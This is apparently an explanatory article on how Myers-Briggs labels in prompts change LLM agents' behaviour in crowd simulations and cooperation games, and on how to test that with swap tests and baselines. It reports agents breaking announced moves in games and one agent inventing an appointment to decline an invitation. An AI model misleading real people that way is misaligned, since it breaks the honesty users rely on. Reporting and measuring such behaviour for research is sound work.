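# Language-model agents given Myers-Briggs personalities: what changes in their social behaviour, and how much of it comes from the model

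## Personality types, language-model agents and what a fair test needs

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types, each with a four-letter name such as ISTJ or ENFJ. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed it in the 1940s from the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, and coaches, career counsellors and employers still use it widely. More recently, researchers have begun assigning the types to agents, which are programs run by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write in an agent's instructions that it is, for example, an ISTJ, then place it in a simulated world with other agents and observe its behaviour. At one simulated club fair, an agent turned down a friend's invitation, and the model generated text that gave personality as the reason.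 Testing whether personality played any part requires knowing what the types are, how these agents work, and which runs to compare.

### The four axes

Each axis of the questionnaire has two poles, which The Myers-Briggs Company, the test's publisher, treats as preferences, much like being left- or right-handed.

- Extraversion or introversion (E/I) concerns where people get their energy: from other people and things, or from their own thoughts. One test item, which appears in *Personality, purpose, and wellbeing*, a study of telecommuters, asks whether at a party you talk to many people, strangers included, or to a few you already know.
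- Sensing or intuition (S/N) concerns the information people trust: concrete facts, or connections and possibilities. *Teaching Beliefs on Developmentally Appropriate Practice Among Chinese Preschool Teachers* gives a sample item: do you get along better with realistic people or imaginative ones?
- Thinking or feeling (T/F) concerns how people decide: by impersonal logic, or by their values and the effect on others. An item from the same study asks whether you take more care over people's rights or their feelings.
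- Judging or perceiving (J/P) concerns how people run their lives. Someone who plans a day trip hour by hour leans towards J, and someone who sets off and sees what turns up leans towards P.

A type takes one letter from each axis, in that order, with N for intuition because I already stands for introversion. Two options on each of four axes make 16 types. An ISTJ is introverted, sensing, thinking and judging. An ENFJ differs from an ISTJ on three letters, so an experiment that compares only those two types cannot show whether introversion caused a difference in behaviour.

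### How the types hold up in people

The most common criticism of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is that it sorts people into one of two categories on each scale, even though most people score near the middle. Elissar Gerges, in The Skeptic's *The problem with Myers-Briggs* (2026), gives the example of two people who score 49 and 51 on an introversion scale. The test labels one an introvert and the other an extravert, though they are nearly identical. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, compared MBTI results from 267 men and 201 women with self-ratings and peer ratings on another personality questionnaire. They found no support for true either/or preferences or for distinct types, and concluded that the test measured four fairly independent dimensions.

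Pittenger (1993) reviewed the literature in *The Utility of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* and found too little evidence for the test's claims. In another article that year, quoted in *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, Pittenger reported that as many as half of the people who retake the test after only five weeks get a different type.

The Myers-Briggs Company gives a similar figure, with about 50 percent of people getting the same four letters on a retest. It adds that 90 percent keep at least three letters and that the separate scales are steady, with retest correlations between .81 and .86 over periods of up to 15 weeks. These figures are consistent. If each letter has an 85 percent chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the chance that all four stay the same is 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent, and the chance that at least three do is about 89 percent.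 *Mind to move*, a study of runners, cites better agreement for the single letters, a median of 90 percent over four weeks, but under the same assumption only about two in three people would keep their type. The four-letter code is therefore much less reliable than the scales underlying it.

There is little newer evidence on this point. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, pooled 193 studies and found that people's answers to the items within each scale were highly consistent (.845 to .921, where 1 is perfect). The only retest studies in their sample came from the test's manual, though the Myers & Briggs Foundation notes that their search missed several from the early 2000s.

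The MBTI's record on prediction is even weaker. In *How good is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator for predicting leadership-related behaviors?*, Zárate-Torres and Correa (2023) gave 529 business students in Colombia the MBTI and a leadership questionnaire, and found only a weak relationship between the two. The Myers-Briggs Company warns employers against using the test for hiring, saying it measures preference, not skill. It also acknowledges that no meaningful studies have examined whether the test predicts job performance.

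The most persuasive defence of the Myers-Briggs inventory keeps its four scales but drops its 16 types. In *Are Scores on the MBTI Totally Meaningless?*, which appeared on the publisher's own site, the psychologist John A. Johnson (2016) accepts that no personality inventory is reliable enough to sort people into 16 boxes, and proposes reporting each scale as a matter of degree. He argues that the four scales resemble four traits that psychologists already accept, that those traits predict important life outcomes, and that the scales should therefore predict those outcomes too. This is plausible but indirect, because a scale that overlaps with a predictive trait may not predict as well as the trait does.

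Most personality research uses the Big Five model, which scores everyone by degree on openness (curiosity, readiness for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness, concern for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). *BlossomPsy* (2026), which describes an AI system for giving people MBTI assessments, cites McCrae and Costa's work linking E/I to extraversion, S/N to openness, T/F to agreeableness and J/P to conscientiousness. *Healthy Lifestyle Behavior, Goal Setting, and Personality among Older Adults* reports that F goes with higher agreeableness, N with higher openness and J with higher conscientiousness. None of the four axes corresponds to neuroticism. The links to extraversion and agreeableness matter most for social behaviour, but they are correlations, and an agent with an F in its profile has not received the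 same instruction as one whose profile calls it highly agreeable.

The test's weakness in people doesn't settle whether a type name can change what a language model does. An actor asked to play a typical Scorpio and then a typical Virgo can give two different performances, whether or not astrology has any merit. The weakness does limit what we can infer from simulated ISTJs about people who score as ISTJ. The four-letter code in an agent's instructions is also the one part of the instrument that Johnson was willing to drop.

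### Why simulation builders use the types anyway

*On Text-based Personality Computing* (2022), a review of 60 papers on personality and text, counted 45 that used the Big Five and 14 that used the MBTI. It recommends the Big Five because its continuous scores keep more information and its questionnaires have had far more validation. Most builders who choose the MBTI know this. *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023), for example, calls the MBTI pseudo-science but still uses it as a rough measure of language models.

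Researchers use the MBTI for practical reasons. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) notes the criticisms of the MBTI but still prefers it because four binary axes are easier to use and evaluate than five continuous ones. For example, changing one letter of a type is easier than writing "somewhat above average in extraversion" into an instruction. *BlossomPsy* adds that users already know the types and that plenty of labelled text exists. *PANDORA Talks* (2020), which presents a collection of Reddit comments with their writers' personality data, found the MBTI considerably more popular than the Big Five among social media users, which makes type labels easy to collect.

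Researchers were giving Myers-Briggs types to artificial agents before language models. In *Toward a Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Model of Agent Behavior in Multiagent Teams* (2010), Salvit and Sklar simulated termites that gather food on a grid and carry it to piles. They covered two axes, sensing/intuitive (S/N) and judging/perceiving (J/P), and hand-coded the effect of each letter. A sensing termite heads for the nearest food, while an intuitive one heads for the largest cluster in sight, even if it is distant. With no food in sight, the sensing termite returns to where it last found some, and the intuitive one explores new ground. A judging termite picks a target and does not look again until it arrives, while a perceiving one looks again after every step and may change course.

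These few rules produced large differences. On a grid of 200 by 200 squares, over 1,000 time steps and averaged over four runs, the SJ termite delivered 23.25 pieces of food, the SP 12.00, the NJ 11.75 and the NP 2.25. A termite moving at random delivered 0.25. Salvit and Sklar then shrank the grid to 100 by 100 and shortened the termites' sight. SJ still came first, with 28.25, but NJ and SP, which had been nearly equal, now differed, at 18.25 and 14.75. The rules for each type had not changed, so the new gap came from the new conditions. Termites also collected less on average in teams of five of the same type than when working alone, because they kept heading for the same food.

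In this design, we know that the personality caused the behaviour because the programmer coded the link between them. The type labels have no effect of their own, so Salvit and Sklar's termites would have gathered exactly as much food if their types had been named after colours. The interpretation of the types is open to dispute. An earlier model by Campos and colleagues treated S/N as a difference in how an agent plans, whereas Salvit and Sklar treated it as a difference in what the agent picks out from its surroundings. They also worried that developers might unconsciously build their own personality type into their agents. They left E/I and T/F, the axes that concern dealings with others, to future work.

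With a language model, by contrast, the experimenter writes "ISTJ" and no rule, and the model supplies the effect from the large amount of text about the types in its training data, which describes ISTJs as quiet, orderly and dutiful. That makes the social axes easy to simulate. It also means that nobody has specified what the letters should do, so the only way to learn their effect is to change them and observe how the agent's behaviour changes.

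### What an agent is, and how it gets a personality

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In these experiments, an agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly. At each turn, the program gives the model a text containing a profile (name, background, perhaps a personality), a memory of earlier events, a description of the present situation and a list of possible actions, such as speaking, moving or joining a group. The program then extracts the action from the model's reply, carries it out in the simulated world and adds the result to the memory. The model itself does not change between turns, so anything the agent has "learned" is in the text that the program feeds back in.

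Experimenters can put a personality into this loop in three ways. The simplest is a bare label, a single line in the profile that names the type and leaves the model to supply all the content. The second is a written description, for instance of a reserved person who likes order and has a few close friends. A description relies less on the model's associations with the type, but it works somewhat like a hand-written rule. If it mentions a dislike of crowds and the agent then avoids a crowd, the agent has followed an instruction, and the run shows little about introversion. The third is to train the model further on text that suits the type. This changes the model's internal settings, so the experimenter cannot remove the personality by deleting a line from the profile, and a fair comparison needs a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on neutral text.

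### Separating the label from everything else

If an agent labelled ISTJ declines an invitation, the label may be the reason. But models have default tendencies, and the underlying model may decline most invitations of that sort whatever the agent's profile contains. The situation and the agent's memory may also explain the refusal. For example, the agent may have already agreed to be somewhere else, or the invitation may have come at the end of a long, tiresome conversation. The refusal may also be due to chance, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the program usually draws from them at random. The same agent in the same situation can therefore accept on one run and decline on the next.

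Telling these apart requires comparing rates rather than looking at one refusal. The label effect is the change in how often an agent does something when only its personality label changes. If p(L) is the share of runs in which the agent declines under label L, with the model, situation and memory held fixed, the effect of moving from label A to label B is p(B) − p(A). The unlabelled baseline is p with no personality label.

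Suppose the ISTJ agent declines in 80 runs out of 100, the ENFJ agent in 30, and an agent with no label in 78. The two labelled agents differ by 50 percentage points, but the ISTJ label accounts for only 2 of those points and the ENFJ label for the other 48. Without the unlabelled baseline, the gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of the ISTJ's introversion. Salvit and Sklar did not need such a baseline because a termite without rules has no particular behaviour (their random walker is a different sort of comparison), whereas a language model without a label still behaves in some definite way.

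The number of runs matters as much. If the true rate is around one half, ten runs under each label give a difference with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so two identical agents will often differ by 20 points by chance. A hundred runs under each label reduce the standard error to about 7 points. Fifty agents in a single simulation do not count as fifty independent runs, because they react to one another and one early quarrel can affect everything that follows.

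The direct way to measure a label's effect is a swap test, in which the experimenter re-runs a situation with the labels exchanged or removed and everything else unchanged. For example, if Anna, an ISTJ, declines invitations from Ben, an ENFJ, the experimenter swaps their labels but keeps their names, histories and circumstances the same. If the refusals move to Ben with the ISTJ label, the label matters, but if Anna still declines, something else in her profile or position is responsible. Changing one letter at a time, such as ISTJ to ESTJ, can then link the effect to a single axis.

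Holding all else fixed is difficult because the agents have memory. An agent that has spent twenty turns as an introvert has a record full of short conversations and quiet evenings, and that record still makes a refusal more likely if the experimenter changes the label only at the moment of the invitation. A change at that point measures the label's effect on the choice itself. If the label is changed from the first turn, the result also includes its effect on the agent's history, but the two agents no longer face quite the same situation when the invitation arrives.

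## An invitation declined at a simulated club fair

Animators usually build a crowd from three layers of code. One gives each figure a goal, such as leaving the room, another plans a path to it, and a third makes small corrections along the way to avoid collisions. The method suits evacuations, but at an ordinary gathering the figures look robotic because they never stop to talk, wait for a friend or change their minds. Liu, Shatzel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Crowds Dynamics from Language-Driven Multi-Agent Interactions*, tried to fix this by having a language model write the figures' conversations and set their goals. The declined invitation comes from one of their two test scenes.

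The simulated university club fair has 50 agents. Thirty walk around as visitors and 20 stand still as club staff. The program randomly assigns each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, and it also randomises where the visitors start and which club they head for. Seven of the staff know that the international centre is giving away T-shirts.

According to Liu and colleagues, an agent's profile holds an ID number and its Myers-Briggs type, which is close to a bare label. The program separately keeps a list of the agent's friends, a note on its state of mind (empty at the start), its current goal, a set of steering values, an image of what it can see and a record of its last 50 events.

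### How a conversation becomes a walk

Every 100 frames, or two seconds of animation, the program looks for agents standing within 1.5 metres of one another and puts them in groups of up to six. It then calls the language model once for each group, supplying the time, a description of the fair and the data of every agent in the group. The model's reply determines who joins in, whether they talk, and what each one says.

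A second kind of call handles movement for one agent at a time. It gives the model that agent's data, which now includes the conversation. The model's reply keeps or changes the agent's goal and steering values, and adds a short summary of the decision to the agent's record. Between calls, ordinary crowd-simulation code moves the agents.

The steering value that matters most for company is cohesion. Each agent i has a cohesion weight κᵢ and a list of companions, and at every time step the program pulls the agent towards them with a force of

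κᵢ × Σ (ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the agent's own position, ℓⱼ is a companion's, and the sum runs over the list. (Liu and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would drive companions apart, so this is presumably a slip.) With κᵢ at 0 there is no pull. With κᵢ at 1 and a single companion three metres away, the pull is three units, and it drops to one unit when they are a metre apart, much like a spring. A similar weight, alignment, nudges the agent to match its companions' speed and direction, and a separation force keeps them from walking into each other.

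Agents 22 and 36 show the whole sequence. At frame 199, agent 22 is already at the kayaking club and agent 36 is walking there. By frame 384, both are talking to agent 2, who works at the stall. One visitor asks whether anything else is happening that day, agent 2 mentions the free T-shirts, and the conversation ends with a suggestion to go and see together. The movement calls then change both visitors' goals from the kayaking club to the international centre. Agent 22's cohesion rises from 0 to 1.0 and agent 36's from 0 to 0.8, and each has the other on its list. Agent 36's alignment also rises from 0 to 0.7 because it is following agent 22. They walk side by side and reach the international centre by frame 1294, about 18 seconds of animation later.

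Larger groups form the same way. As agents 26, 46 and 50 near the gardening club, agent 42 asks to join them, saying it was on its way to the international centre but this sounds fun. Agent 26 agrees, and all four walk on together.

The steering formulas do not include Myers-Briggs type, so the letters can affect an agent's path at the club fair only by changing the text that the model generates, either a line of conversation or a new value for κ. In Salvit and Sklar's termite simulation, by contrast, a letter selected a rule that the programmers had written.

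### The refusal

Agents 24 and 34 are friends. Agent 24 is an ENFJ on its way to the music club, and agent 34 is an ISTJ on its way to the caving club. They meet at about frame 329, and agent 24 invites agent 34 along. Agent 34 mentions the caving club. Agent 24 says the music club is nearby and a visit would be quick. Agent 34 calls the idea tempting but says it has promised to meet someone at the caving club. They agree to catch up later and walk off in different directions.

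Liu and colleagues also print the model's reasoning for this conversation. According to this reasoning, agent 24 is excited and outgoing and may try persuasion, while agent 34 is reserved and focused on the caving club and, being "an ISTJ and goal-oriented", might resist and suggest meeting later. From this, the researchers conclude that the outcome was "strongly influenced by the agents' personalities", and that the agents take personality traits into account.

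The labels did affect the model's reasoning. The model had both types in its input and wrote about them with roughly the associations that anyone familiar with the types would expect. But the claim is about the outcome, and the only evidence for it is one conversation, which Liu and colleagues did not re-run with the labels swapped or removed.

Agent 34 may have declined because it was already heading to the caving club, rather than because of its personality type. The program had picked that club at random, regardless of type, so an agent of any type would have had the same reason to say no. The model's reasoning mentions both the destination and the type but doesn't indicate how much each one counted. Agents don't always stick to their destinations, though, since agent 42 gave one up in a single sentence. Liu and colleagues don't report agent 42's type. If it were also an ISTJ, the personality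 explanation would look much weaker, and if it were an ESFP, somewhat stronger.

Agent 24's behaviour also fits the claim poorly, since it could have gone along to the caving club but never offered to. The two agents have nearly opposite labels, yet both kept their own goals. The model's text attributes this to reserve and focus in one agent and to excitement about music in the other.

With 30 visitors and 16 types, the run had about two visitors per type, too few to say anything about ISTJs in particular. But it should have had around 15 introverts and 15 extraverts. Liu and colleagues could have roughly checked the E/I axis by counting how often each group accepted invitations, but they chose illustrative episodes instead.

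Agents also turn down invitations without any Myers-Briggs label. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town of 25 agents with short prose biographies, one of whom planned a Valentine's Day party. Twelve agents received an invitation and five came. In interviews, three of the other seven cited conflicts, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show, an excuse much like agent 34's. The remaining four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to go. Yet the party's host rarely refused other agents' suggestions, even ones that didn't fit her interests, and Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made the agents too cooperative. The model is long out of date, so its refusal rates are no guide to those of newer models. The study does show that the refusal rate without personality labels can be high for one kind of request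 and low for another, and nobody has measured it for invitations at the club fair.

### One writer, two characters

The printed reasoning describes both agents in the third person. It calls a brief conversation "highly probable", predicts what each agent might say, and adds that the exchange will not change their immediate goals. It reads like a writer's outline for a short scene, as one would expect when a single call receives both agents' data and produces both agents' lines. It is poor evidence of how agent 34 deliberated, because the call did not run agent 34 separately.

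By contrast, for their other scene, in which a painting falls off a museum wall, the researchers print reasoning about individual agents' movements, written in the first or second person. In one first-person passage, agent 2 decides to head for the entrance and perhaps tell the staff about the damage. The museum agents have tastes in art instead of Myers-Briggs types, so their choices are not evidence about the labels' effects. A similar passage for agent 34, from the movement call that left the caving club as its goal, would have been closer to the decision at issue.

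Agent 34 says that it has promised to meet someone, but the printed reasoning mentions no such promise, and the program had chosen the agent's destination at random. The agent could have made an appointment in an earlier conversation, but by frame 329 there had been time for only three or four rounds of dialogue. More likely the model made the promise up, as people do when they want to decline politely. The agent therefore gives two reasons for declining, an appointment in the dialogue and its temperament in the reasoning, and either, both or neither may have affected the decision.

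Having one model write both parts can itself change whether characters agree. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of generating the same social scenes. In one, a single model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In the other, each character had a separate model call that saw only that character's information. When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, the single model's buyer and seller reached a deal 94 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for separate agents. In scenes where two strangers tried to find a mutual friend, the single model could see both lists of friends, so it brought up the right name earlier, on average about 13 percent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 percent for separate agents.

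The dialogue step at the club fair is close to the single-writer arrangement. If it shares the tendency to agree, refusals should be uncommon there, and this one would need some explanation beyond the model's habits. That favours Liu and colleagues only slightly, because haggling is different from inviting a friend to look at a stall, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for these comparisons. The leaking of information seems to persist in newer models. *Resonant Minds* (2026) again found that a single writer with full information was better at reaching the characters' goals and worse at keeping their secrets. The T-shirt conversation may be a mild case of the same thing, since the visitor happens to ask what else is on, and happens to ask one of the seven staff members who know.

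*Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of social simulation with language models, calls the behaviour of such agents "closer to a stage play than to a simulation". That suits Liu and colleagues, who wanted to animate crowds that form and break up groups without a script, and succeeded. A friend who sometimes says no makes a crowd look less uniform, and an animator doesn't need to know whether the assigned personality type caused the refusal. The method also works with standard path-planning and steering code, so a studio could add it to an existing system. Liu and colleagues base their claim of greater realism on examples, without viewer ratings or comparisons with real crowds, but the examples do show varied and sensible movement. The episode is a problem only when someone reads it as a finding about personality.

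### A swap test for agent 34

The missing test would be easy to run. The experimenter saves the program's state just before the two friends meet, including their positions, records and goals, and re-runs the meeting many times from that point. Agent 34 keeps its ISTJ label in half of the runs and is labelled ESFP in the other half. Within each half, it is on its way to the caving club in some runs and has no destination in the others. A run counts as a refusal if agent 34 does not then set off for the music club, whatever it says in the conversation, because agents sometimes express interest and fail to turn up, as four did in the simulated town.

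The numbers below are invented, with 200 runs in each cell.

| Agent 34's label | Already going to the caving club | No destination |
|---|---|---|
| ISTJ | 90% refuse (180 runs) | 40% refuse (80 runs) |
| ESFP | 80% refuse (160 runs) | 15% refuse (30 runs) |

When agent 34 has a destination, the label effect is 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two rates p and q, with n runs each, is √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n], which is 3.5 points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about ±7 points, so the true effect probably lies between 3 and 17 points. Without a destination, the label effect is 40 − 15 = 25 points, with an interval of about ±8.

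Reading across each row of the table shows the effect of the destination. In this invented case, having somewhere else to be raises refusals by 50 points for the ISTJ and 65 for the ESFP. This is a much larger effect than the label's, although the label has a real effect in both columns. The label's effect also differs between the columns by 15 points, with an interval of about ±11, so how much the ISTJ label matters would depend on whether the agent has somewhere else to be.

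The same table shows how little one refusal reveals about the label's effect. If the ISTJ label never turns a refusal into an acceptance, 160 of the 180 refusals in the top left cell would have happened under the ESFP label too, and only 20 depended on the label. In the top right cell, 50 of the 80 refusals depended on it. Agent 34's situation was that of the top left cell. A model could generate the same paragraph about a reserved, goal-oriented ISTJ in all 180 of those runs, but the label would have changed the outcome in only 20 of them.

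Liu and colleagues say a model call takes around five seconds. Each run needs one dialogue call and two movement calls, so the 800 runs would take a little over three hours if the calls ran one after another.

A fuller version would add an unlabelled baseline and an ESTJ row, to isolate introversion. It would also separate the effect of the label from that of the memories the agent built up under it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) did this by swapping two agents' personas and memories separately, in all four combinations.

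### Simulations that counted

Roughly similar comparisons by other researchers make it quite plausible that a label could affect a decision like agent 34's. In one task in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents described as highly extraverted reached agreement in 80 percent of cases, against 40 percent for agents low in extraversion. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, found that the difference between extraverted and introverted agents was clearer in ice-breaking conversations than in negotiations. They suggested that having a goal may suppress the difference, which could also apply to an agent on its way to the caving club.

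The closest thing to a swap test in a crowd scene is the simulated office fire in *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Agents received up to five increasingly alarming messages about the fire and chose after each one whether to evacuate, carry on or panic. The study ran 100 agents for each of six personality descriptions. By the end, all the conscientious agents had left and most of the neurotic ones had panicked, while only 20 percent of the extraverted ones had evacuated. One extraverted agent saw thick smoke and flames but stayed at its desk to avoid losing its progress on some code.

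The sixth description was neutral, and all the agents given it evacuated, just as the conscientious agents did. One conscientious agent explained its exit with the words "I recognize my duty to keep the workplace safe". That reason fits the label, but the conscientious label had no effect on the final decision to leave when compared with the neutral description.

The study has weaknesses as a test of personality. Each profile set one trait high and the other four low, so the extraverted agent's instructions also called it careless, negligent and uncooperative, and any of those words might explain why it stayed where it was. The neutral profile listed the adjectives for both ends of every trait instead of leaving personality out. Calzolari and colleagues also set the randomness of the model's output very low. This made a hundred agents with the same description closer to a hundred copies of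 one agent than to a hundred independent runs, and it probably contributed to the many results at or near 0 and 100 percent.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, compared agents with and without personalities. Their 100 agents moved towards or away from one another on a plane while playing a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. When each agent remembered its latest encounter with every other agent, those with Big Five scores in their instructions had 3.75 neighbours on average, and those without had 7.12. Agents with no memory averaged 17.6 neighbours with the scores and 15.8 without, so memory had the larger effect, cutting the number of neighbours by more than half in both cases. At the club fair, agent 34 had a record of up to 50 events when it met agent 24, and any of them could have affected its reply.

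The underlying model can matter as much as the situation. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds hearing an ambiguous alarm and varied only their average neuroticism, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 runs at each level. Crowds averaging 0.3 showed visible signs of alarm 4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent at 0.6 and 98 percent at 0.9. The effect was large partly because the instructions told the model to take personality into account when updating each agent's emotions. Durupinar then tested single decisions outside the crowd on four underlying models, changing one input at a time and drawing 40 samples for each combination. Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness made little difference, but how strongly personality affected the response depended on the model. Liu and colleagues do not name the model they used.

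## Cooperation, defection and honesty in two-player games

The games that economists use to study cooperation are easier to score than the club fair, where someone had to read a conversation to decide whether an agent had refused. Each player picks one of two moves, and the rules turn the pair of moves into points, so a swap test takes little effort to run. Several research groups have run such games with labelled agents, and most also ran agents with no label.

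### Two games and their points

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Hawk-Dove, they contest something both want, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, used these points:

| Moves | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|
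| Both cooperate / both play Dove | 3 each | 2 each |
| One defects / one plays Hawk | 5 to the defector, 0 to the other | 3 to Hawk, 1 to Dove |
| Both defect / both play Hawk | 1 each | 0 each |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always scores more points by defecting. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

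Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because a partner can punish a defection later. A partner playing tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against this partner, a player who always defects earns 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates earns 30.

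In Hawk-Dove, neither move is always better. If the partner plays Dove with probability p, Dove scores 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p points on average and Hawk scores 3p, so Hawk scores higher only when p is above one half. A purely selfish player who expects the partner to play Hawk should play Dove, so we can't read every Dove as a sign of kindness.

### One message, then a move

Besta and colleagues wrote three styles of personality prompt. The shortest is one line telling the model to respond from, say, an ISFP perspective. Another names the type and adds background that a language model summarised from the founding literature on the types. The longest describes the type over several paragraphs without naming it, covering how such a person communicates, leads, solves problems and copes with stress.

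In each round of a game, both agents send one message, read the other's message, and then move. Neither knows the other's type, and each is led to believe that it is playing a human. The instructions tell each agent that messages are not binding, that the goal is to win the most points without concern for fairness, and that it should take its personality into account. In all the games, both agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

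The largest difference was between Thinking (T) and Feeling (F) types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, T types defected in about 90 percent of rounds and F types in about 50 percent. T types also switched moves less often, at a mean rate of 0.07 compared with 0.16 for F types. Besta and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between planning and flexibility, and recommend T agents for structured negotiations and F agents for tasks that need quick adaptation.

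The switching figures don't support that reading, because an agent that nearly always defects can't switch often. If an agent chose each move independently and defected 90 percent of the time, two successive moves would differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If it defected half the time, the probability would be 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The T types switched at about 39 percent of their chance rate and the F types at about 32 percent, so the F types were, if anything, steadier. This is only a rough check, since an average of 50 percent could combine agents that always defect with agents that never do. But the T types' lower switching rate looks like a by-product of their higher defection rate, so it shouldn't count as a second finding about personality.

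Besta and colleagues measured honesty by counting how often an agent made the move it had just announced. Introverts did so in about 54 percent of rounds and extraverts in about 33 percent, and introverts were more honest in every game they tried. Judging types were also somewhat more honest than Perceiving types, though the appendix describes the differences on every axis except extraversion/introversion as small and unsystematic.

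This kind of honesty rate counts an agent as honest if it promises to cooperate and then does, or if it announces a defection and carries it out, although its partner fares very differently in the two cases. In one game that Besta and colleagues print, both agents propose mutual cooperation, but one defects and wins 5 to 0. To tell whether introverts betrayed their partners less often or just warned them more often, we would need to know how often each personality type promised to cooperate.

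The wording of the prompts could also explain the gap. The long descriptions of the INTJ, INTP and ISFJ all call their communication honest, while those of the ESTP and ESFP call theirs persuasive. However, the description of the ESTJ, another extravert, also mentions honesty. Besta and colleagues do not say which prompt style they used for the games. If it was the long one, some introverts were in effect instructed to be honest.

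They also report that introverts wrote longer rationales and took longer to respond, and interpret this as a sign of deeper deliberation. But longer text takes a model longer to generate, so the slower responses may only reflect the length of the rationales, and a long rationale may not show deliberation.

### What the games leave out

Besta and colleagues use an agent with no personality label as a comparison when they assess stories written by the different types. Their text gives no defection rate for this agent in the games, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap between T and F types comes from each label. The competitive instructions alone might produce a high rate of defection.

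The text also doesn't give the number of games each type played, and it calls the T/F difference in defection statistically significant without naming a test. In the worst case, all the rounds within a game go the same way, so each game counts as one observation. By a rough calculation, the defection gap of 90 against 50 percent would then be significant at the usual 95 percent level with fewer than ten games on each side, while the honesty gap would need about 40. The T/F result is therefore likely to hold even if the experiment was small, but the honesty result may not.

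Besta and colleagues ran the games only on GPT-4o, so none of the game results can be compared with a second model's. They used the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-235B for the stories and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the personality test described below. They say they present representative results and omit data that "does not yield relevant insights". Selecting results is understandable with 16 types and many tasks, but it makes it hard to know how many comparisons found no difference.

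### Checking that the label took

Before running the games, Besta and colleagues tested whether a prompt gave an agent the intended type. They had the prompted agents answer the 60 items of 16Personalities, an online questionnaire that returns a four-letter type, and repeated each item five times. The scores separated clearly on E/I, T/F and J/P, but less clearly on S/N. They conclude that the prompts reliably induce the traits.

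However, the prompt for each item also contains four worked examples, one for each axis, answered the way the target type should answer. For an introvert, one example is a statement about enjoying impromptu get-togethers with a large group of friends. The sample answer is to disagree, with the explanation that introverts find such events overwhelming. The agent then rates a new statement, for instance that it finds networking with strangers daunting. A model could get this right by extending the pattern in the example, even if the prompt named no type. Passing shows that the model complies with a prompt, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do in a game, where the prompt contains no worked answers.

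The printed version of this prompt has an INFJ heading and examples that fit an INFJ, but its instruction is to answer as an INTJ. This is probably a typing error, but a deliberate mismatch would make a better test, because the T/F items would show whether the model followed the label or the examples. Giving the test with the label alone and with the examples alone would also show this.

### All sixteen types against each other

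In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same points, no messages and a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Every type played itself and every other type, giving 136 pairings, and each pairing played ten games of 20 rounds.

F types again cooperated more than T types, in 76.4 percent of rounds compared with 21.7 percent. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts, at 51.8 percent compared with 46.2 percent. The S/N axis made a difference of about one percentage point, and J/P made none.

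Qiu also ran agents with no personality and no information about their partner's type, and they cooperated only 7.4 percent of the time. Qiu describes this behaviour as random in the main text, but a random player would cooperate in half the rounds. Compared with this baseline, the T types cooperated about 14 percentage points more often and the F types about 69 points more often. Llama agents with a T label usually defect, but the label isn't the cause, because the model defects even more often without one. The effect that needs explaining is the large rise in cooperation with an F label.

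The comparison is imperfect because the unlabelled agents played each other and so almost always met defectors, while half of a T agent's partners were F types. But partners' earlier moves had little effect on Llama 3.2's choices. When Qiu deleted the record of earlier rounds from the prompt, the average cooperation rate stayed at about 49 percent and the T/F gap remained.

The prompts give a simple reason for much of the F effect. Qiu describes the INTJ as extremely independent, averse to being controlled and rarely swayed by emotions, and the ENTJ as liking to control the situation. The INFJ, ENFJ and ESFJ are all described as valuing "harmony and cooperation", which is close to an instruction in a game where one of the two moves is called COOPERATE.

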